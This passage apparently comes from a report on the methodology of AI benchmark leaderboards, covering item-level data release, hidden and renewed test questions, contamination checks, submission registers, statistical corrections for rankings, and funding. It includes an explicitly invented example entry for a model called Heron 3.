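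The main objection to releasing item-level data is that the questions end up in training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can use the releases to filter those questions out, and that operators can delay publication, restrict access to verified researchers or hold some questions back. Filtering is a weak answer because it works only if developers want to do it. Delay and restricted access are better, though they postpone outside checks until the models may have been replaced.

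Operators could also release the scores for each question without the questions themselves. *Every Eval Ever* already gives each question a fingerprint, a code computed from its text and correct answer, so identical copies of a question have the same code. A table of fingerprints and scores would let outsiders compare two models question by question and estimate how difficult each question is, but not judge its quality.

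Evaluators already have the models' answers when a run ends, so they can release them without running the models again. Staff still have to convert and check the files, and somebody has to maintain the archive.

### Public, hidden and renewed questions

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) from its design (the account of what the test measures and the evidence that it does so). They recommend hiding the content and publishing the design, as the College Board does with the SAT, the American university entrance test. The College Board keeps questions still in use secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

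The AI benchmark HELM publishes both its questions and its design, whereas Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards hide the questions and reveal little about the design. NIST, the US standards institute, comes closer to the recommended approach. It tests companies' face-recognition software on images that it keeps secret, often even after the test ends, and publishes detailed results.

| Questions | Main strength | Main weakness |
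|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can check the questions and repeat the test | Developers can train on them |
| Hidden | Developers find it harder to train on them | Outsiders must trust the operator |
| Regularly renewed | New models have had little chance to see them | Scores from different editions are not directly comparable |

Hiding test questions from AI models is harder than hiding them from pupils, because an evaluator who tests a closed model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could store them. A hidden test is therefore most reliable for models that finished training before its first use. For later models, it depends on the developer's promise not to keep the questions or train on them.

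An operator that hides its questions and sells services to the developers it tests has a conflict of interest that outsiders cannot easily investigate. Truong and colleagues therefore want operators to disclose who chose the questions and how. An independent auditor with access to the questions could check more, but this would add to the cost.

Operators can also hide how much each part of a test will count. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 economic model by Ederer and colleagues, in which someone announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. An index could give coding either 70% or 30% of the total. Training only for coding would then be a large risk, so a developer might spread its effort more evenly. The result depends on the developer disliking risk and knowing its own strengths better than the operator does. The argument is theoretical and would need a trial on a real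 leaderboard.

### Keeping a renewed test comparable

Operators can connect two editions of a test by reusing some questions, running the same frozen models on both editions, or, preferably, doing both. Results from the shared questions and models provide the data for the linking formulas described earlier.

Suppose this year's edition reuses 100 questions from last year's. The new leader solves 78 of them and last year's leader solved 70. If the new model solved 15 that the old one missed and missed seven that the old one solved, its eight-point lead has a standard error of 4.6 points, which is too large to establish an improvement. With 400 shared questions and the same proportions, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the improvement would be clear. But reused questions have been in use for longer and are more likely to have leaked.

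Frozen models help detect such leaks, and together with shared questions they can separate causes that look alike in a chart of top scores:

| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Frozen models score differently on the shared questions than they did last year | The harness or grader has changed |
| Frozen models score the same on the shared questions but lower on the new ones | The new questions are harder |
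| New models lose much more on the new questions than the frozen models' results predict | The new models may have trained on the shared questions |

For example, suppose the frozen models score 60% on the shared questions and 50% on the new ones, and a new model scores 85% on the shared questions. If both groups of questions separate models equally well, the logistic formula predicts that the new model will score about 79% on the new ones. A score of 65% would be a good reason to suspect contamination.

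This check works only if the frozen models are older than all the questions, because training on the shared questions would distort the link. But old models eventually fail almost everything on a hard test, so the operator has to replace them and run the old and new models together each time. Each replacement adds error. If each link has a standard error of one point and the errors are independent, a scale with nine links has a standard error of three points.

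The references also have to remain available. When a company withdraws a closed model, the operator has only its stored answers. A new grader can mark those answers again, but the model cannot attempt new questions. The operator should run the model on the next edition before the company withdraws it. If that isn't possible, the operator should keep the old score with its date and leave the model out of the current ranking. Open models make better references, provided the operator saves both the weights and the software that runs them. Saving the weights alone is not enough, since the blank answers in the HELM records came from an open model whose weights had not changed.

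On Arena, frozen references have already removed most of an apparent decline caused by drift in voters' standards. But they cannot make a scale reliable if the questions that link its editions are defective.

### Registering every submission

A register of submissions would let readers see how many attempts preceded a published score. Before each run, the developer would enter the exact model version, the evaluation harness and the number of earlier attempts. The leaderboard operator would publish every result after a fixed delay, even if the developer had since withdrawn that version.

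On Arena, developers could test many versions privately and release only the best. A register would reveal the other attempts. The operator could also remove any advantage from luck by retesting the chosen version on new questions and publishing only that score.

A register costs little to run, but developers may object that it reveals unreleased products. A delay of several months in publishing entries would largely meet that objection. A more serious limit is that the register covers only the operator's own tests. If the questions are public, a developer can try a hundred versions on its own computers and register one. Registration therefore works best with hidden questions. The Ladder also limits what contestants learn from repeated attempts, but it withholds scores that a register would preserve for later researchers.

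### Intervals and tied models

Operators also report selectively, usually without meaning to, when they announce the differences that stand out in a long list. Suppose 20 models are equally good. They form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level produces 9.5 false differences on average. Each model appears in 19 pairs, so false differences tend to occur together. Even so, if chance affected all the models alike, about 92% of such leaderboards would contain at least one false difference.

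The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.026%. On a 200-question test where the gap between two models has a standard error of 2.8 points, a gap of 5.5 points is significant in a single planned comparison, but with 190 comparisons the gap must be about 10.2 points. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more true differences, because it applies the strictest level only to the clearest difference and relaxes it slightly for each one after that. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more permissive and aims to keep the expected share of claimed differences that are false at 5%.

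These corrections often leave most of a ranking intact. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared all 36 pairs of models on its leaderboard with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, and 34 differences remained significant. The other two were between neighbours, including a 1.2-point gap between Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *evalci* (2026) used Holm's method and could not separate three of the eight neighbouring pairs among nine models on MMLU, even with 14,042 questions. It had only the models' overall scores. Item-level data would have allowed a question-by-question comparison, which can detect smaller differences.

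Operators can turn the results into a range of possible ranks for each model. The range runs from one plus the number of models shown to be better to the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse. If a test finds no differences among 20 models, every range runs from 1st to 20th. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gives one method that makes each model's range reliable by itself and another that makes all the ranges reliable together. A reader looking for a winner across the whole list needs the second method. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also provides ranges for rankings based on people's judgements, and counts a model as top five only if its whole range lies there.

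Rankings need an explicit rule for ties because two models that each tie with a third may not tie with each other. Suppose models A, B and C score 80%, 76% and 72%, and gaps of five points or less count as ties. A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. One solution is to put A and B in the top group because no model beats them, and C in the next group because A beats it. This grouping reflects the one difference the test established, between A and C, but C may still be as good as B.

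Checking a leaderboard repeatedly causes a similar problem. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked the standings 200 times as results arrived. Ordinary methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs.

One proposed method treats each comparison as a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with $1 and, on each question, bets a quarter of their money that A will beat B. Their money grows by 25% if only A is right, shrinks by 25% if only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks the total.

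If A wins 30 questions and B wins 10, the gambler has about $45, which is above the $20 needed for one comparison. If A wins 20 and B wins 12, the gambler has less than $3. With 20 models, a simple correction for all the possible claims raises the target to $7,600, and reaching it takes about three times as many questions. Khosravi and Huo can often improve on this correction by testing whole orderings of the models instead of separate pairs.

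Their guarantee requires a fixed set of models, each answering the same questions until the operator stops testing it. A site that adds models every week would need to start a new round for each batch, and a site based on votes would need a different method.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, also promise comparisons that allow for "multiplicity", by which they mean repeated benchmarks rather than many pairs of models. Because an index that lists the same test twice gives it double weight, they reduce the weight of benchmarks with similar descriptions. Two identical tests and one unrelated test would get weights of ½, ½ and 1.

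Lin and Lin tested the weighting on 354 model versions by adding four copies of a benchmark. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places under equal weights and 0.63 under the new ones. When models had results for only a quarter of the copies, the new weights did slightly worse than equal weights. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it had reported. The weighting makes an index more stable, but it did not clearly improve predictions of results on other benchmarks. It also gives each model a single ability estimate without a margin of error, so it doesn't address the false differences among 20 equal models.

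### Predictions that could fail

None of these designs lets a ranking support conclusions about anything outside the test. For that, an operator has to state a prediction in advance. The prediction should specify the property being measured, how the ranking should relate to other measures, and a result that would count against the claim.

In a modest example, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* identifies four groups of MMLU-Pro questions that seem to need different skills. The researchers expected scores on one group, which involves multi-step calculations, to agree with two outside tests, one of science and one of mathematics. They expected scores on another group, about applied judgement, to agree mainly with the science test. The results broadly matched these expectations. But the researchers had named the groups after reading the questions, with help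 from GPT-5, and set no threshold for failure, so they rightly call the findings descriptive.

Gringras and Salahshoor used a stricter procedure in their study of academic papers. They registered their hypotheses and methods in a public archive, linked each result that could refute them to a specific claim in their abstract, and listed where they later departed from the plan. Leaderboard operators could do the same at little expense. Evaluation Cards has a field for linking to such a plan. The field is new, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection.

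A registered prediction can still be easy to meet, so it also has to be more accurate than a forecast based on general capability. It should also specify something that the ranking will not predict.

### An entry that meets all four conditions

This invented entry for a model called Heron 3 comes from PlanTrack, a leaderboard of 20 models that began as a test of planning.

| Part of the entry | Contents | Condition it serves |
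|---|---|---|
| Claim | Heron 3 makes valid schedules from long written instructions | Refutation |
| Score | 432 of 600 questions, or 72% (68% to 76%) | Comparability |
| Place | 3rd to 8th of 20, reliable for all the models together | Comparability |
| Conditions | Version of 2 March 2027, high effort, temperature 1, harness 4.1 with public code, run on the developer's own service | Reproducibility |
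| Repeat run | An independent laboratory got 71%, and the two runs agreed on 94% of the questions | Reproducibility |
| Attempts | Three registered versions, which scored 70%, 67% and 73% on separate trial questions; the developer chose the third | Comparability |
| Questions | 400 new and 200 from the last edition; scores for each question available now, full texts in March 2029 | Reproducibility |
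| Link to the last edition | Three frozen open models scored 55% on average then and 49% now, so 72% now equals about 77% then (72% to 82%) | Comparability over time |
| Prediction that held | The ranking would correlate at 0.5 or more with the share of real delivery schedules that dispatchers accept, and would improve a forecast from general capability. It correlated at 0.71 and cut the forecast error by 12% | Transfer |
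| Prediction that failed | The ranking would correlate at less than 0.5 with a test of reading long texts. It correlated at 0.82 | Refutation |
| Correction | The operators withdrew the claim that PlanTrack measures planning in general, and will shorten the instructions in the next edition | Refutation |

The range of places means that two models are demonstrably better than Heron 3 and 12 demonstrably worse. A newspaper could use this entry to report that dispatchers tend to accept more schedules from models that rank well, but not that Heron 3 is the fifth-best planner in the world.

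The evidence that one prediction failed is stronger than the evidence that the other succeeded. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.82 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.6 to 0.9, all above the limit of 0.5. A correlation of 0.71 is compatible with values from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the link with dispatchers' decisions needs another test. The entry is still useful to whoever runs that test, because it specifies what to repeat and which explanation to rule out.

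### Who would pay, and who benefits from the present system

People's time would probably cost more than computing. In *Every Eval Ever*, one agent system averaged about $0.70 per task. At that price, running 20 models twice on 600 questions would cost $16,800. If an expert needs five hours to write each new question, at $100 an hour, the 400 new questions would cost $200,000. If dispatchers spend ten minutes on each schedule, with 300 schedules per model, they would need 1,000 hours, or $50,000 at $50 an hour. Computing would then be about 6% of the total.

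Sharing records saves money by avoiding repeated work. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 results in their collection would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending on the model prices they assume. They consider this estimate too low because they assumed short questions and left out agents, failed attempts and human grading.

Evaluation infrastructure has been described as a public good, which everyone needs but "no single entity has sufficient incentive to build it alone". A company that pays for careful tests bears the whole cost, while its competitors can read the results for free. Volunteers can fill part of the gap, but HELM stopped adding new evaluations when it moved to volunteer maintenance. Foundations can start a project, as Schmidt Sciences did by funding the research behind OpenEval, but grants usually end. Governments can plan further ahead,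 and NIST's face-recognition tests are a precedent for a public body that examines commercial products. Developers could pay through a compulsory fee, but if they chose which operator to pay, operators would have a reason to please them.

Developers with good marketing benefit most if no one builds a system for combining ranking results. They can choose their own harness, report only the tests that suit them and announce a first place when their lead might be within the margin of error. A company that benefits from private testing would also lose an advantage if every attempt became public. Leaderboard operators may prefer frequent changes at the top because these attract more visitors than a list of tied models. Leaving out the settings is also less work, so missing records don't prove that anyone has these motives.

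Other developers would gain from better records. A small, little-known company with a strong model needs to prove its quality to customers, and even a famous company may struggle to persuade buyers who distrust its charts. Large buyers could therefore require bidders to report the harness and the number of attempts behind a score, and to provide an independent repeat run, before accepting it. Developers would then have a commercial reason to pay for records that their competitors can also use.
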